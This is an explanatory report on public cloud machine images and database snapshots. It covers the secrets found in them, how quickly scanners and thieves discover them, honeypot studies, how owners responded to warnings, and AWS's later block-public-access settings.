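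Google Cloud was the last of the three to be scanned. In *GCP CloudQuarry*, Agavriloae and Josephs, who also ran the AWS scan, listed 12,893 public images and successfully processed 8,437. They searched more broadly than they had on AWS, collecting files with any of 150 name endings and running a secret-finding program over all of them, but found no secrets. They had left out images with paid licences to save money, and they suggest that future searches might have the most success with those images.

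Chance is unlikely to explain this. At the AWS rate, 8,437 images would have held about 38 working Amazon keys. Even at Tita's much lower rate they would have held about four, and the probability of finding none would be roughly 2% if the keys were scattered independently.

Agavriloae and Josephs's explanation is that Google allows only marketplace vendors and approved publishers to make an image public, and probably checks what they publish. The claim about who can publish seems to be wrong. Google Cloud's *Manage access to custom images* contains instructions for sharing an image with all signed-in users of Google's server service, including those outside the customer's organisation, and doesn't mention any need for approval.

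Google does restrict the listing of images. Its customers keep their images in containers called projects. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the function that lists images, a request returns only the images in the project it names, not public images in other projects. Google Cloud's *gcloud compute images list* describes a command that also covers a fixed set of public projects, such as those for Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora CoreOS and Windows. If a small company made an image public by mistake, neither the function nor the command would show it to a stranger who didn't know the name of the company's project.

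The scan may therefore have covered mostly operating systems from established publishers. The post does not explain how the researchers compiled their list, but the smallest and largest images they processed were both versions of Fedora CoreOS, which is in the fixed set. On AWS they had discarded images from large publishers because they expected to find nothing in them, so finding nothing in similar images on Google's cloud is very weak evidence about Google's rules and no evidence about what its ordinary customers have published by accident.

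Google's design may still protect those customers, for a different reason. According to ramimac.me, this kind of leak requires that customers can make images public and that outsiders can list them. Google Cloud meets the first condition but apparently not the second, because outsiders can't list ordinary customers' images. Customers also can't open a whole project to everyone, so a stranger would probably need to know both the image's name and the project's. Google Cloud could have many exposed images that nobody has counted, but they would be much harder to find than the ones on AWS.

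### Has the leak rate fallen since 2011?

The number of Amazon keys per 100 images looks as if it has dropped by almost two-thirds on AWS:

| Scan | Cloud | Images | Amazon keys | Keys per 100 images | Counted only working keys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugiel and colleagues, disk-backed images | AWS | 1,100 | 14 | 1.27 | No |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | AWS | 5,303 | 67 | 1.26 | No |
| Security Café | AWS | 26,778 | 121 | 0.45 | Yes |
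| Tita | Azure | 15,000 | 7 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Agavriloae and Josephs | Google Cloud | 8,437 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The first two rows count every key, while the third counts only keys that worked, so these figures don't establish a trend.

 If about 36% of the 2011 keys still worked, the rate of working keys would have been 0.45 per 100 then as well.

Nobody can now check whether the true share was above or below the break-even share of 36%, and evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle it. Truffle Security, a company that makes secret-finding software, has tracked Amazon keys that leaked through code repositories and other public sources. According to SC Media's *Thousands of active AWS access keys remain publicly exposed*, the company extracted 64,024 different keys and could test 10,616 of them, of which 88% still worked in August 2026. Those working keys, more than 9,300 in total, make up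 only about 15% of all the keys extracted. The break-even share lies between 15% and 88%.

The choice of images distorts the comparison in the other direction. The 2011 groups selected images with little filtering and included those from vendors. Security Café kept only images from small publishers, who are probably more likely to leave a key behind, and this should have raised its rate. Dividing its 121 keys by the number of images in the full catalogue would give about one key per 26,000 images, but that assumes the 3.1 million images it never opened contained no keys.

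The scans also searched in different places. Security Café systematically searched the history of Git repositories, where it found many of the keys, whereas the early studies looked for keys mainly by file name. But Security Café counted each key only once, even if it appeared in several images, and the 2011 papers don't say whether their counts exclude duplicates.

The close agreement between the two early studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both groups searched the same catalogue in the spring of 2011, and Balduzzi's group tried every image in two of the areas that Bugiel's group sampled. Some of the 14 keys are probably among the 67.

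## How long must a database snapshot be public before someone copies it?

A few minutes can be enough if someone's program checks the list of public snapshots in that time. In autumn 2022 Mitiga, a company that investigates break-ins to cloud accounts, checked the list for Amazon's RDS databases every hour for a month. It saw 2,783 public snapshots, about two-thirds of which were public for no more than two days. It is much less clear whether criminals check as often. When another security company made a decoy disk snapshot public in 2023, nobody seems to have copied it.

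Security Café made its list of machine images once, in December 2023, and then worked through it. An image that was public only for one afternoon in November would not have been on the list. Mitiga checked repeatedly, so it could catch exposures that short.

### A month of hourly checks

Mitiga's program did what a thief's would do, and The CyberWire's *Amazon RDS may expose PII* quotes its steps. Every hour, the program listed the public snapshots and copied the new ones into Mitiga's account. It then created a database from each copy and reset the master password to get in. It saved the table and column names and up to 10,000 lines from each table, then deleted the database to save money. The study ran from 21 September to 20 October and covered every Region except seven that AWS leaves off until a customer enables them.

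Dark Reading's *Thousands of Amazon RDS Snapshots Are Leaking Corporate PII* gives the first two figures below, and the third is what remains of the total:

| Time public | Snapshots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole month | 810 | 29% |
| One to two days | 1,859 | 67% |
| Neither of these | 114 | 4% |

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon RDS snapshots found to be leaking personal information* (2022) and CPO Magazine's *Amazon RDS Snapshots Leaking Troves of Personal Identifiable Information (PII)* report the same split. The Hacker News, which received a report from Mitiga, instead reports that 810 snapshots were public for anything from a few hours to weeks, and that just over 250 of those were public for 30 days. It doesn't mention the 2,783. The first version is probably right, since the other outlets agree on it, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number of long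 exposures.

One of Mitiga's examples was public for less than four hours, so "one to two days" may well mean that a snapshot appeared in the list on one or two dates, however briefly.

That example came from a dating app that had already shut down. One table in its database listed about 2,200 users, with their email addresses, birth dates, scrambled passwords and links to personal photos, and another held their private messages. A car rental agency's database was public for the whole month. VentureBeat's *Amazon RDS snapshots allow extensive leakage of personally identifiable information (PII)* describes 51 columns and 10,000 rows of rental transactions, including customers' names, contact details and marital status. Mitiga's program saved at most 10,000 rows from any table, so the full table could have been much longer. A third database, apparently from a telephone app company, was also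 public all month. It recorded logins, including the access tokens that the app used in place of passwords.

Mitiga could often work out who owned a snapshot, even though snapshots aren't labelled with their owners' names. Many owners had put their company's name in the snapshot's name or in the database's main username. Where the username was a person's name, the researchers looked that person up on LinkedIn to find the employer.

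The total of 2,783 covers all the public snapshots, whether or not they held personal data, although Dark Reading reported in its headline that thousands were leaking it. *Publicly shared RDS snapshot*, from Datadog Security Labs, says that AWS introduced public sharing for database snapshots in 2015 because data scientists had asked for it. Some of the 810 long exposures were therefore probably deliberate. Mitiga looked at 650 snapshots, chosen because their owners had published few others and their names didn't suggest a test, according to a table of earlier research on ramimac.me. None of the press accounts gives the number of these that held personal data. In the abstract of their 2023 talk, *Oops, I Leaked It Again*, Szarf and Karmi, two of the Mitiga researchers, wrote of "hundreds of databases" a month, which fits the 650 better than it fits the headline's thousands.

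### Sharing for "just a few minutes"

A developer who wants to give a copy of a database to a colleague in another AWS account can share a snapshot with that account alone, but this may require someone else's permission. If the snapshot is unencrypted, she can instead make it public, wait for her colleague to copy it, and make it private again. In *Amazon Relational Database Service exposing PII via cloud 'snapshots'*, Weigand quotes Mitiga's explanation that this saves people from "having to deal with roles and policies", which are AWS's rules about who may do what.

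Mitiga's chief technology officer, Ofer Maor, told VentureBeat that a user may share a snapshot for a few minutes and think it is fine or, worse, forget that it is public. If a developer forgets, an exposure meant to last perhaps ten minutes can last months.

AWS emails customers when they make a database snapshot public. In Mitiga's test, the email arrived after 23 minutes. That would help a developer who forgot her snapshot was public, if she read the email, but a developer who shared hers for only ten minutes would already have made it private.

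According to CPO Magazine, the researchers thought briefly public snapshots were more likely to contain data that the public should never see. This makes sense, because someone who publishes a data set for others to use would normally leave it up. But automated tests could also account for many of the 1,859. When the security researcher Rami McCarthy, who runs ramimac.me, searched a similar list in 2024, he had his program skip names containing words such as "canary", a common term for a small test that software runs on a schedule. A program that publishes and deletes an empty snapshot every day would add 30 brief exposures to a month's count without exposing any data.

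### What an hourly check misses

A scanner that checks the list at fixed intervals will find a snapshot only if a check happens while the snapshot is public. Suppose the checks are *T* hours apart and the snapshot is public for *d* hours, starting at a random time. The scanner finds it if it became public in the last *d* hours before a check. Those hours make up *d* of every *T*, so the probability of finding it is *d*/*T*, or 1 if *d* is at least *T*.

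With hourly checks, an exposure of 15 minutes therefore has a 25% chance of showing up. Less frequent checks do far worse:

| Time public | Chance with hourly checks | Chance with daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% | 0.3% |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 1% |
| 23 minutes | 38% | 1.6% |
| 4 hours | 100% | 17% |
| 2 days | 100% | 100% |

The third row is for an owner who makes the snapshot private as soon as AWS's email arrives, assuming the email takes as long as it did in Mitiga's test. That snapshot would still have had a 38% chance of appearing in Mitiga's results. The dating app's snapshot was public for four hours, so an hourly scanner would certainly have seen it, but a daily scanner would have had a five-in-six chance of missing it.

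Mitiga's count is therefore too low for the brief sharing that its researchers warned about. They would have missed about eleven five-minute exposures for every one they saw. The 2,783 figure covers nearly all the exposures of an hour or more in the Regions they searched, and an unknown fraction of the shorter ones.

More than one person may be checking for public snapshots. If five people each check hourly, at independent times, the chance that all five miss a 15-minute exposure is 0.75^5, or about 24%, so at least one of them sees it about 76% of the time. A thief could also check more often. Someone who checked every minute would see practically every exposure in the table, but would then have to copy the snapshot before the owner made it private. Morris said his program could do this with disks.

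### What a single check sees

Checking the list only once distorts the picture even more, because snapshots exposed for a long time are much more likely to be on it than those exposed briefly.

Imagine that ten one-hour exposures and one 30-day exposure begin every day. Short ones make up ten out of eleven, or 91%, of all exposures. To find how many are open at a typical moment, multiply the number that begin each day by how many days each lasts:

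- Short exposures: 10 × 1/24 = about 0.4
- Long exposures: 1 × 30 = 30

So a researcher who looks once will see about 30 snapshots, about 99% of them long exposures. She might conclude that nearly everyone who makes this mistake leaves the snapshot public for weeks, when 91% of exposures last an hour.

Mitiga's figures show the same effect on real snapshots. The 1,859 brief exposures lasted one to two days each, so between 62 and 124 of them would have been open at a typical moment, alongside the 810 that were open all month. Someone checking once would have found about 900 snapshots, roughly 90% of them public for the whole month. Among all the snapshots exposed at any point in the month, that share was 29%. If many of the brief exposures really lasted only hours, a single check would have found even fewer of them.

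This also affects comparisons between studies. In a count published in 2018, Duo found 373 public RDS snapshots belonging to 227 accounts in one pass through the lists. The comparable figure from Mitiga, four years later, is about 900, or about two and a half times as many. Using Mitiga's figure of 2,783 instead would wrongly suggest that the number had grown more than sevenfold.

You also can't tell from a single check how long a snapshot has already been public. The list gives the date when the owner made the snapshot, but she may have shared it much later. The age of the database is an even worse guide. The dating app's database dated from April 2016, but its owner took the snapshot in October 2022, during the study. Similarly, Weigand mentions a database that was created in 2015 and was still public, but it may not have been exposed for all seven years. Weigand does say, however, that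 one snapshot had been available for several years.

### One look at DocumentDB

In a 2024 study, McCarthy looked for public snapshots of DocumentDB, an Amazon database service that stores records as documents instead of in tables. Nobody seemed to have searched these snapshots before. His single check found something, but it could easily have found nothing.

His request returned 634 snapshots, but only 52 were from DocumentDB. The rest were from other databases, and the list included them because DocumentDB is built on RDS and shares its commands. He then removed 27 whose names began with "mydocumentdbcluster", which looks like a name from a set of instructions, and three with names that suggested testing. That left 22, and 21 of those had a size of zero.

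The last one was about 3.5 terabytes and contained the database of the American cinema chain Cinemark's Brazilian business. One collection held 8,418,642 user records going back to about 2010, with varying combinations of name, email and home address, phone number, date of birth, Brazilian taxpayer number and scrambled password. Another held 10,752,176 payment records with the cardholder's name, the card's expiry date and only the first and last digits of its number.

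The rate of leaks could be higher than one useful snapshot in 634, because McCarthy didn't open the 582 snapshots that weren't from DocumentDB. He also doesn't report the sizes of the 30 he removed by name, and a company can easily load real customer records into something it calls a test. The number of DocumentDB snapshots may also have been unusually high. In an update to his post, McCarthy says that someone named Scott found an error in AWS's documentation that was causing more customers to expose these snapshots, and got AWS to fix it. That could explain the 27 with the same name, if customers were copying an example word for word.

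McCarthy writes that the Cinemark snapshot had been public for only a few days when he did the research. It was created on 14 March 2024, and he first tried to warn Cinemark by email on 16 May. He doesn't say when he ran the scan. If it was in May, the snapshot must have been private for about two months before someone made it public. If it was in March, the data of more than eight million people was public for about ten weeks. Either way, it stayed public for at least eight days after his first email, until Cinemark closed it on 24 May.

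If McCarthy had looked a week earlier, he would probably have found no customer data and might have reported that DocumentDB had no serious problem. He suggests that regular monitoring would find more short exposures.

### Do criminals look too?

In 2022 Mitiga found that AWS recorded nothing in the owner's account when an outsider copied a public RDS snapshot or created a database from it. AWS confirmed this and accepted a request to add such a record. If a thief had copied the car rental database and sold the customers' details, the agency could not have used its logs to trace the theft to the snapshot. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

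A decoy gets around part of this problem. Between January and May 2023, researchers at the security company Orca left Amazon access keys in several kinds of public place and waited for someone to use them. The keys worked, but they gave access to nothing of value and alerted the researchers whenever anyone tried them. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) gives these results:

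| Where the key was | First access | First use of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | Not recorded | 2 minutes |
| A web page | 3 minutes | Never |
| Storage buckets | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Packaged software in Amazon's public registry | 4 months | 4 months |
| Packaged software on Docker Hub | Never | Never |
| A public disk snapshot | Never | Never |

A bucket is an online folder in Amazon's storage service, and a stranger has to know or guess its name to find it. Visitors found only one of Orca's 13 buckets unaided. The one-hour figure is for buckets whose names the researchers had posted on public websites.

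Orca concluded that there was not much automated searching of disk snapshots. Its evidence is the most direct available in either direction, but it comes from one snapshot. If strangers copied the average public snapshot once every 50 days, at random times, a decoy that was public for all five months would still have had about a 5% chance of not being copied. If they copied each one once every five months, the chance would have been 37%. So the result makes it unlikely that somebody copies every public disk within days, but it doesn't rule out slower or more selective searches.

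The decoy was also a disk snapshot, one of tens of thousands on the public list. A thief looking for databases would have had only several hundred snapshots to search, many with a company's name attached. An unused key doesn't prove that nobody read the data, since intruders got into four of Orca's other decoys, including the web page, without using the keys there.

Orca's report says that public data will be compromised at some point "wherever you store" it, but two of its own decoys survived the whole study. The researchers' explanation for Docker Hub probably applies to snapshots too. Thieves tend to search where it is easy, and people can read code on GitHub's website but have to download packaged software to see what is in it. nelson.cloud's *Publishing Fake AWS API Keys on My Site* describes a similar test in which someone tried a decoy key about two minutes after it appeared in a file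 on a personal website.

Academic researchers have studied the scanning of storage buckets in much more detail. Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023), in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, set up 112 decoy buckets in February 2022 and left them open for six months. They named 48 after companies, universities and government bodies, and gave another 40 random names that nobody could guess. Each bucket held the same nine files, including a fake client list and a private login key.

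A stranger listed the contents of the first bucket, "walmartdownload", within 40 minutes. But nobody downloaded a file from any bucket until day 27, and the average time to a first download was 78 days. Buckets named after companies attracted the most visitors, while those with random names got very few, even when the researchers had leaked those names.

In October 2022 the group set up another 120 buckets for one month and named them after 60 of the largest American companies. Each contained encrypted fake financial data and a readable document with a username and password for a server that supposedly held the key. The researchers ran the server, refused every login, and changed the password in the document every hour so that they could match each login attempt to the download it came from.

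Visitors from 182 internet addresses downloaded the document. Eight of them tried the login, making more than 3,000 attempts in total. The password needed three extra digits, and three of the eight tried all 1,000 possibilities. Only one visitor wrote to warn the supposed owner and then asked for a reward.

Izhikevich and colleagues count all eight as malicious because the document made clear that the server belonged to someone else. But one of them used addresses belonging to NetSPI, a company that tests other firms' security. That one found a bucket, read the document and tried the password within three minutes. Some of the people who search for exposed data evidently work in security, and the owner can't always tell them from thieves.

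These results come from storage buckets and may not apply to snapshots. Snapshots should be easier to find, because AWS lists them, but reading them takes more work and is less anonymous. In the first experiment, visitors from 99.9% of the addresses did not identify themselves to AWS. Copying a snapshot requires an AWS account, which a careful criminal would have to steal or open under a false name. A visitor can also look at the file names in a bucket before deciding whether to download anything, but has to copy a snapshot to see what it contains.

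Both criminals and spies have stolen snapshots. *Catalog of AWS Customer Security Incidents* (2021), which McCarthy maintains under the name ramimac, includes the 2016 Russian military intelligence operation against the Democratic National Committee, in which the intruders copied snapshots of the committee's servers to their own AWS accounts. It also lists the theft of a database snapshot from the security company Imperva, reported in 2019. In both cases the intruders had broken in first. The catalogue deliberately leaves out incidents that began with an exposed data store, so it can't show how often thieves take snapshots that are already public. A review of breaches in 2022 by Datadog Security Labs does cover exposed storage. It counts close to 20 publicly reported breaches from public buckets, but mentions public database snapshots only as something researchers had found.

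Maor told VentureBeat that Mitiga had seen "several attacks and research" involving public disk snapshots in the previous few years, but he gave no details. The attackers may have found snapshots that careless owners had left public, or they may have broken into accounts and made the snapshots public themselves. Mitiga had begun its own study by asking how an intruder already inside an account could get a database out, and one of the methods it tried was to take a snapshot and make it public.

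## Had the owners forgotten these copies, and did they act when told?

Some owners had probably forgotten their copies, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could see what a public copy contained and sometimes how long it had been public, but they rarely learned why someone had made it public or whether anyone remembered it. After researchers warned them, owners at least partly fixed 95 of 160 leaks in public storage buckets. But 90 days after Security Café wrote to companies about the Amazon keys it had found in machine images, 111 of the 121 keys still worked. Many of those warnings may never have reached anyone who could act.

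### What might the owner have forgotten?

An owner might publish a copy on purpose and remember it, but overlook a secret inside it. This is common with machine images, because people publish them for others to use, and it fits the leftover keys that Bugiel's group found in 2011.

An owner might make a copy public because it is convenient. In a rare case where the motive is known, TechTarget reports that a client of Croatian consultants shared its Jenkins snapshots so that people could use them remotely. Owners may then forget to undo the sharing. Mitiga's Ofer Maor told VentureBeat that some database snapshots stay public for "months or years, possibly unintentionally". Tenable, a security company cited by ITPro, explains secrets in exposed storage in a similar way. It says developers give themselves extra access for a short job and forget about it, so the access becomes permanent. An owner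 who forgets a setting in this way may still remember the copy.

Someone who misreads the sharing setting, or follows faulty instructions, never knew that the copy was public and so had nothing to forget.

Finally, an employee or an automated tool might make a copy without telling the security team, so it never enters the team's inventory. The employee may still remember it. Backups can belong to database administrators, application teams or the people merging two companies' systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, discusses an exposed backup at the accounting firm EY, where the researchers who found it struggled to work out which team to contact.

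The main studies can separate these causes only partly:

| Study | What it shows about the cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, disk snapshots | Some disks held things no owner would want to publish | Whether the owner misread the setting, forgot it or never knew of the copy |
| Security Café, machine images | Images from small publishers held working keys | Whether the owner meant to publish the image |
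| Mitiga, database snapshots | Some exposures lasted a day or two, others all month | Whether the long ones were deliberate |
| McCarthy, DocumentDB snapshots | Many had the same name, as if customers had copied an example | Who made Cinemark's snapshot public, and why |

How long a copy was public doesn't reliably show whether its owner forgot it, because a research data set that a university publishes for years looks the same in the list as a backup that someone forgot for years. The contents can sometimes settle whether the owner wanted strangers to read the copy, but they don't show whether she remembered it.

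The newest figures suggest that most exposures are too short to have been forgotten. Aryon, a security company, estimated that 3,731,699 AWS resources are briefly public each year, or about 10,200 a day, often for only minutes or hours, according to Help Net Security's *ShutterGap* (2026). If an exposure ends that quickly, a person or program has closed it. Mitiga's brief exposures would come to only about 23,000 a year, but those were all databases, while Aryon counted every AWS service that allows public sharing.

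Automated programs probably cause a large part of the exposures in Aryon's total. Help Net Security notes that large companies may be more exposed because they rely on automation and divide the work among many teams. The article opens by describing all 3.7 million resources as highly sensitive, but later says only that a sample test found private information, so the number of harmful exposures could be much smaller than 3.7 million. Aryon's figure also leaves out long exposures, which would include forgotten copies.

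### Can someone publish a copy by accident?

Agavriloae and Josephs, who ran the scan of machine images, don't think anyone publishes an image by accident. According to Security Café, an owner who publishes one in the control panel has to turn off an account-wide setting, wait ten minutes, go to the image and type "confirm" in a window that explains the risks. The researchers suggest instead that the owners lacked awareness.

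A stray click is very unlikely to publish an image this way, but the steps don't prove that the owner understood what she was confirming. Duo suggested that some customers took "public" to mean public within their own organisation, and someone who believed that might click through the warning. The account-level setting is also fairly recent, so owners of older images didn't have to turn it off. And a script can publish an image without showing a warning.

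Making a database snapshot public takes fewer steps. According to AWS's *Sharing Amazon DocumentDB cluster snapshots*, the owner selects a snapshot, chooses "Share" from a menu and, if the snapshot is unencrypted, can pick "Public". The documentation error mentioned on ramimac.me made accidental exposure even easier. A customer who copies an example from the official manual has good reason to think it is safe, and may publish a snapshot without meaning to.

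Even if that error produced all 27 DocumentDB snapshots with matching names, most of them were probably practice databases, and nothing links the error to Cinemark's snapshot. The error is good evidence that faulty instructions can expose copies, but it is only weak evidence that many valuable copies have been exposed this way.

Agavriloae and Josephs's account fits images published by hand in recent years, but the documentation error shows why it doesn't apply to every kind of copy. Both are consistent with an owner who deliberately chose "Public" without intending to give strangers her data.

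### How old images drop out of sight

Most AWS customers can't see an old public image in the catalogue, but they can still use it. AWS (2022) announced in March 2022 that it would mark public images as deprecated, or out of date, once they were two years old. Images already older than that would be marked on 30 July. AWS wanted to stop customers from accidentally starting servers with outdated software.

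According to AWS's *Deprecate an AMI*, a deprecated image disappears from the catalogue and from the lists that other accounts normally get. Anyone who knows the image's identifier can still start a server from it. Other customers can also ask for a list that includes deprecated images, as Agavriloae and Josephs did to find old images as well as new ones.

Their article describes deprecated images as no longer accessible from the web control panel, but this is true only for people who don't own them. Owners still see their own deprecated images there and keep paying to store the snapshots behind them. On the AWS re:Post help forum, a user explaining why someone couldn't find a public image called this a "pretty confusing experience".

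The owner, who is the only person who can delete an image, can therefore still see it after it is deprecated. But if she looks for it from a different account and can't find it, she may wrongly conclude that it is no longer public. Deprecation also makes a stranger less likely to come across the image and warn her, though a thief can still find it by requesting the longer list that includes deprecated images.

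An owner can look up when someone last started a server from an image, which helps her find unused ones. AWS also withdraws public status from deprecated images that nobody uses, which should make private some that their owners have forgotten. But a scan like Security Café's starts a server from every image it opens, which presumably counts as use, so frequent scanning could keep a forgotten image public. Deprecation applies only to images, so a public disk or database snapshot stays public until someone changes its setting or deletes it.

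### Warnings about keys in machine images

The Security Café researchers used the keys they had found to ask AWS for the owners' contact details. Only about five accounts had a valid contact email. About 70 listed a website, which the researchers had to search for an address. For the rest, either the account had too little information to identify the owner or the key didn't have permission to view the contact details.

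They wrote to more than 70 companies and got about five replies. After 90 days they gave AWS a partly redacted list of the keys that still worked, and AWS quickly notified the customers:

| When the researchers checked | Keys still working | Keys that had stopped working since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warnings | 121 | – |
| 90 days after their own emails | 111 | 10 |
| Two weeks after AWS's notice | 58 | 53 |

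In the two weeks after AWS's notice, 48% of the remaining keys were cancelled, compared with 8% in the 90 days after the researchers' emails. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, who couldn't contact every owner. But even if all ten keys cancelled after the emails belonged to the 70 or so companies they wrote to, only about one in seven of those companies had acted. Some of the ten may have been replaced routinely rather than because of the emails.

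AWS had obvious advantages over the researchers because it has an email address for every account and its customers recognise the sender. The researchers' first email gave the account number and the name of the exposed user, called the risk critical, and asked where to send the details. They withheld the details until they knew they had the right company, which was sensible but also made the email look much like a scam.

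The researchers had trouble reaching some owners. One small company's website only had a contact form for booking sales meetings, so they booked a meeting and reported the leak there. A medical institution made them report to an investigation board, where someone from human resources closed the case without asking for details. To reach the financial-technology company whose code was exposed, they had to involve the national computer emergency team.

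The company with $31,717.08 in its Stripe account didn't reply for a week. The researchers then made a payment to it and refunded themselves with the leaked key to prove that the key worked. They found the chief executive's email address through LinkedIn and wrote to him. He answered, and the chief technology officer soon thanked them for the report.

### Cinemark's eight days

McCarthy had similar trouble warning Cinemark about its Brazilian customer database. He published the dates on ramimac.me:

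| Date in May 2024 | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Email to Cinemark's presumed security address | Bounced |
| 16 | Email to AWS's security team | On 20 May, AWS said the customer had to fix it |
| 17 | LinkedIn message to apparent security managers | No reply |
| 20 | Email to a support address | Bounced |
| 20 | Direct message on Twitter | No reply |
| 24 | Blog post published | Fixed within hours, with a reply on LinkedIn |

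Cinemark had no published security contact that McCarthy could find, so quite possibly nobody responsible for the database knew of the problem for eight days. Someone at the company found and closed the snapshot on the day the post was published. This suggests that the company could trace the copy, although the post itself would have told them where to look. McCarthy also thought the snapshot had been public for only a few days when he found it, which would have left little time to forget it.

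McCarthy accepted that the mistake was the customer's but was disappointed that AWS hadn't at least passed on his warning. He wrote that AWS had done so in other cases without making clear how it chose them. Around the same time, AWS notified the owners of the leaked keys that Security Café had found. AWS may have treated the cases differently because a leaked Amazon key lets a stranger into an AWS account, whereas the Cinemark snapshot exposed the customer's own data through a setting that was working as designed.

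### Did owners of public buckets do better?

The most careful study of how owners respond to warnings covers storage buckets. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched about nine million files in 21,756 public buckets on four companies' clouds. The files had extensions that programmers often use for settings and code. The researchers looked only for types of secret they could test without disturbing anything, and found 215 that worked.

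The researchers could identify the owners for 160 of these leaks, though one organisation can have several. Owners had already fixed another five, and the researchers reported the last 50 to the cloud providers. Only Amazon had replied by the time they submitted the paper, and it repeated that the customer was responsible.

A Dutch volunteer group that specialises in such warnings, CSIRT.global, helped find the right people and send the emails from 15 April 2024. A monitoring program then checked for five months whether each secret still worked and whether strangers could still open the file and the bucket:

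| What the owner did | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Closed the bucket and the file, and cancelled the secret | 19 |
| Closed the file and cancelled the secret | 18 |
| Only cancelled the secret | 33 |
| Only closed the file | 19 |
| Closed the bucket and the file | 6 |
| Nothing | 65 |

Owners acted on 95 leaks, or 59%, but cancelled the secret in only 70 cases. In the other 25, anyone who had already copied the file could still use the secret in it. El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that some owners feared cancelling a key because several live systems might depend on it.

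They conclude from the 59% that the leaks were largely unintentional. That is reasonable for the secrets, since hardly anyone publishes a working key on purpose, but it doesn't show that the buckets were public by mistake. In 70 of the 95 cases, the owner left the bucket public after the warning, and in 33 of those the owner left the file public too. We would expect this if owners meant the buckets to be public and exposed only the secrets by mistake, though some may have stopped after the quickest fix.

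One government body had exposed a file containing a key that gave access to 230 buckets. It closed the file the day after the warning, but the monitoring program found the file public again six days later. The researchers assume that an automated system had put it back with the wrong permissions. The owner knew about the file by then, so forgetting can't explain the second exposure. By 24 May the owner had closed the file again but still hadn't cancelled the key.

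New leaks also appeared faster than the team could report the old ones, according to Modat, the company where El Yadmani works. Some of the exposure therefore comes from recent mistakes rather than old files that nobody has cleaned up.

### What does a slow repair show?

Slow repair is weak evidence that an owner has forgotten a copy. A warning first has to reach someone who believes it and passes it to the right person, who then has to find the problem and think it worth fixing. Forgetting matters mainly at that last stage, and many warnings seem to have failed earlier.

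The Amazon keys are the best example because many of their owners got two warnings. Far more owners acted after AWS's notice than after the researchers' emails, though they presumably remembered their images no better. Most of the 53 keys that stopped working in those two weeks must have belonged to people who could have acted earlier if they had received and believed a warning.

The timing of the bucket repairs also fits this explanation. Owners fixed 26 leaks in less than a day and 28 more about a day after the warning. They fixed only 13 between then and day 20, and another 28 after that. The team sent reminders after 30 days if owners had not taken adequate action, so some of the late repairs may have followed a second email. The choice of address may also have mattered, since nine of the 11 organisations the team reached through the address in their privacy policy fixed the problem.

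El Yadmani and colleagues list several possible reasons why owners left 65 leaks alone. Spam filters may have caught the emails, or the recipients may not have trusted them. Some buckets may have had no one managing them after an employee left or a business closed, which is the closest of these explanations to a forgotten copy. A few may have been decoys, like the ones Izhikevich's group set up. The researchers couldn't tell how many leaks each reason explained. They also cite a study of warnings about faulty privacy settings in which about 66% of the problems reported by email were never fixed, so owners often fail to act on warnings about other kinds of problems too.

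Old files aren't necessarily forgotten. Many of the secrets that owners cancelled were in files nobody had changed for years, but had still worked until then. The researchers take the cancellations as a sign that the owners were still using the systems those secrets gave access to.

Some owners had also received automatic notices before any researcher wrote to them. AWS sends emails about public database snapshots, and CPO Magazine mentions a warning in AWS's Trusted Advisor tool. The magazine says owners overlooked these notices or saw them too late. If so, better reminders might not help much, although owners would also miss a notice sent to a mailbox that nobody reads.

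A more basic limit of the repair figures is that the Security Café researchers report only whether the leaked keys still worked, not whether the machine images were still public. An owner can cancel a key without knowing which image it leaked from, so some owners who cancelled their keys may still have a public image they don't remember. Some of the 58 working keys may belong to owners who took the image down and thought that was enough.

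Only the owners could say whether they had forgotten the copies. Twenty organisations replied to El Yadmani's team, and several explained how the leak had happened, but the paper doesn't list their explanations.

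## Can owners now block or detect public snapshots?

AWS account owners can now stop their accounts from publishing machine images and disk snapshots. Amazon added a setting for each in late 2023, but turned on only the image setting by default, and only for accounts with no recent public images. Neither setting covers database snapshots. AWS also logs the copying of shared disk snapshots, though Amazon doesn't state explicitly in its manual whether it logs copies of public ones.

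### The block on public images

AWS introduced block public access for machine images in September 2023. While the setting is on, nobody in the account can make an image public. The setting was off for all accounts at launch, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Block Public Access for Amazon Machine Images* (2023).

AWS turned on Block Public Access for Amazon Machine Images (AMIs) on 20 October 2023 for all new accounts and for existing accounts that had not owned a public image since 15 July, according to AWS's *AMI Block Public Access now enabled for all new accounts* (2023). Every other account has to turn it on itself, even if the owner has since made all the account's images private, according to AWS's *Understand block public access for AMIs*.

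AWS had a good reason for the exception, since the block would have stopped publishers such as Ubuntu from releasing new images. But the exception also covers anyone who had published an image by mistake. Security Café listed the public images in December 2023, about two months after the new default. Every account on that list must have been exempt or have turned the block off, so the default did not protect the accounts whose images leaked 121 working keys.

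If one of those owners turns on the block today, her images that are already public stay public. She has to find each one and make it private or delete it. The setting can take up to ten minutes to take effect, according to AWS's *EnableImageBlockPublicAccess* documentation.

The default block on public sharing is more useful against new mistakes than old ones. Someone who opened an AWS account in 2024 must turn it off before she can publish an image, even if she is in a hurry and didn't know the block existed.

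### The block on public disk snapshots

AWS added a similar setting for disk snapshots on 9 November 2023. AWS (2023) said it was off by default for all accounts, and it still seems to be, since the current manual describes it as something customers can turn on and mentions no automatic default. A Japanese guide from January 2026, Classmethod's *Amazon EBS スナップショットのパブリック共有があるか AWS CLI で確認してみた* (2026), explains how to turn it on in every Region to pass one of AWS's security checks.

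The owner can choose between two modes. "Block new sharing" leaves existing public snapshots alone, while "block all sharing" also hides them from strangers.

| | Machine images | Disk snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Block introduced | September 2023 | November 2023 |
| On by default | For new accounts, and older ones with no public image since 15 July 2023 | Apparently not |
| Effect on copies already public | None | Hides them, if the owner chooses "block all sharing" |
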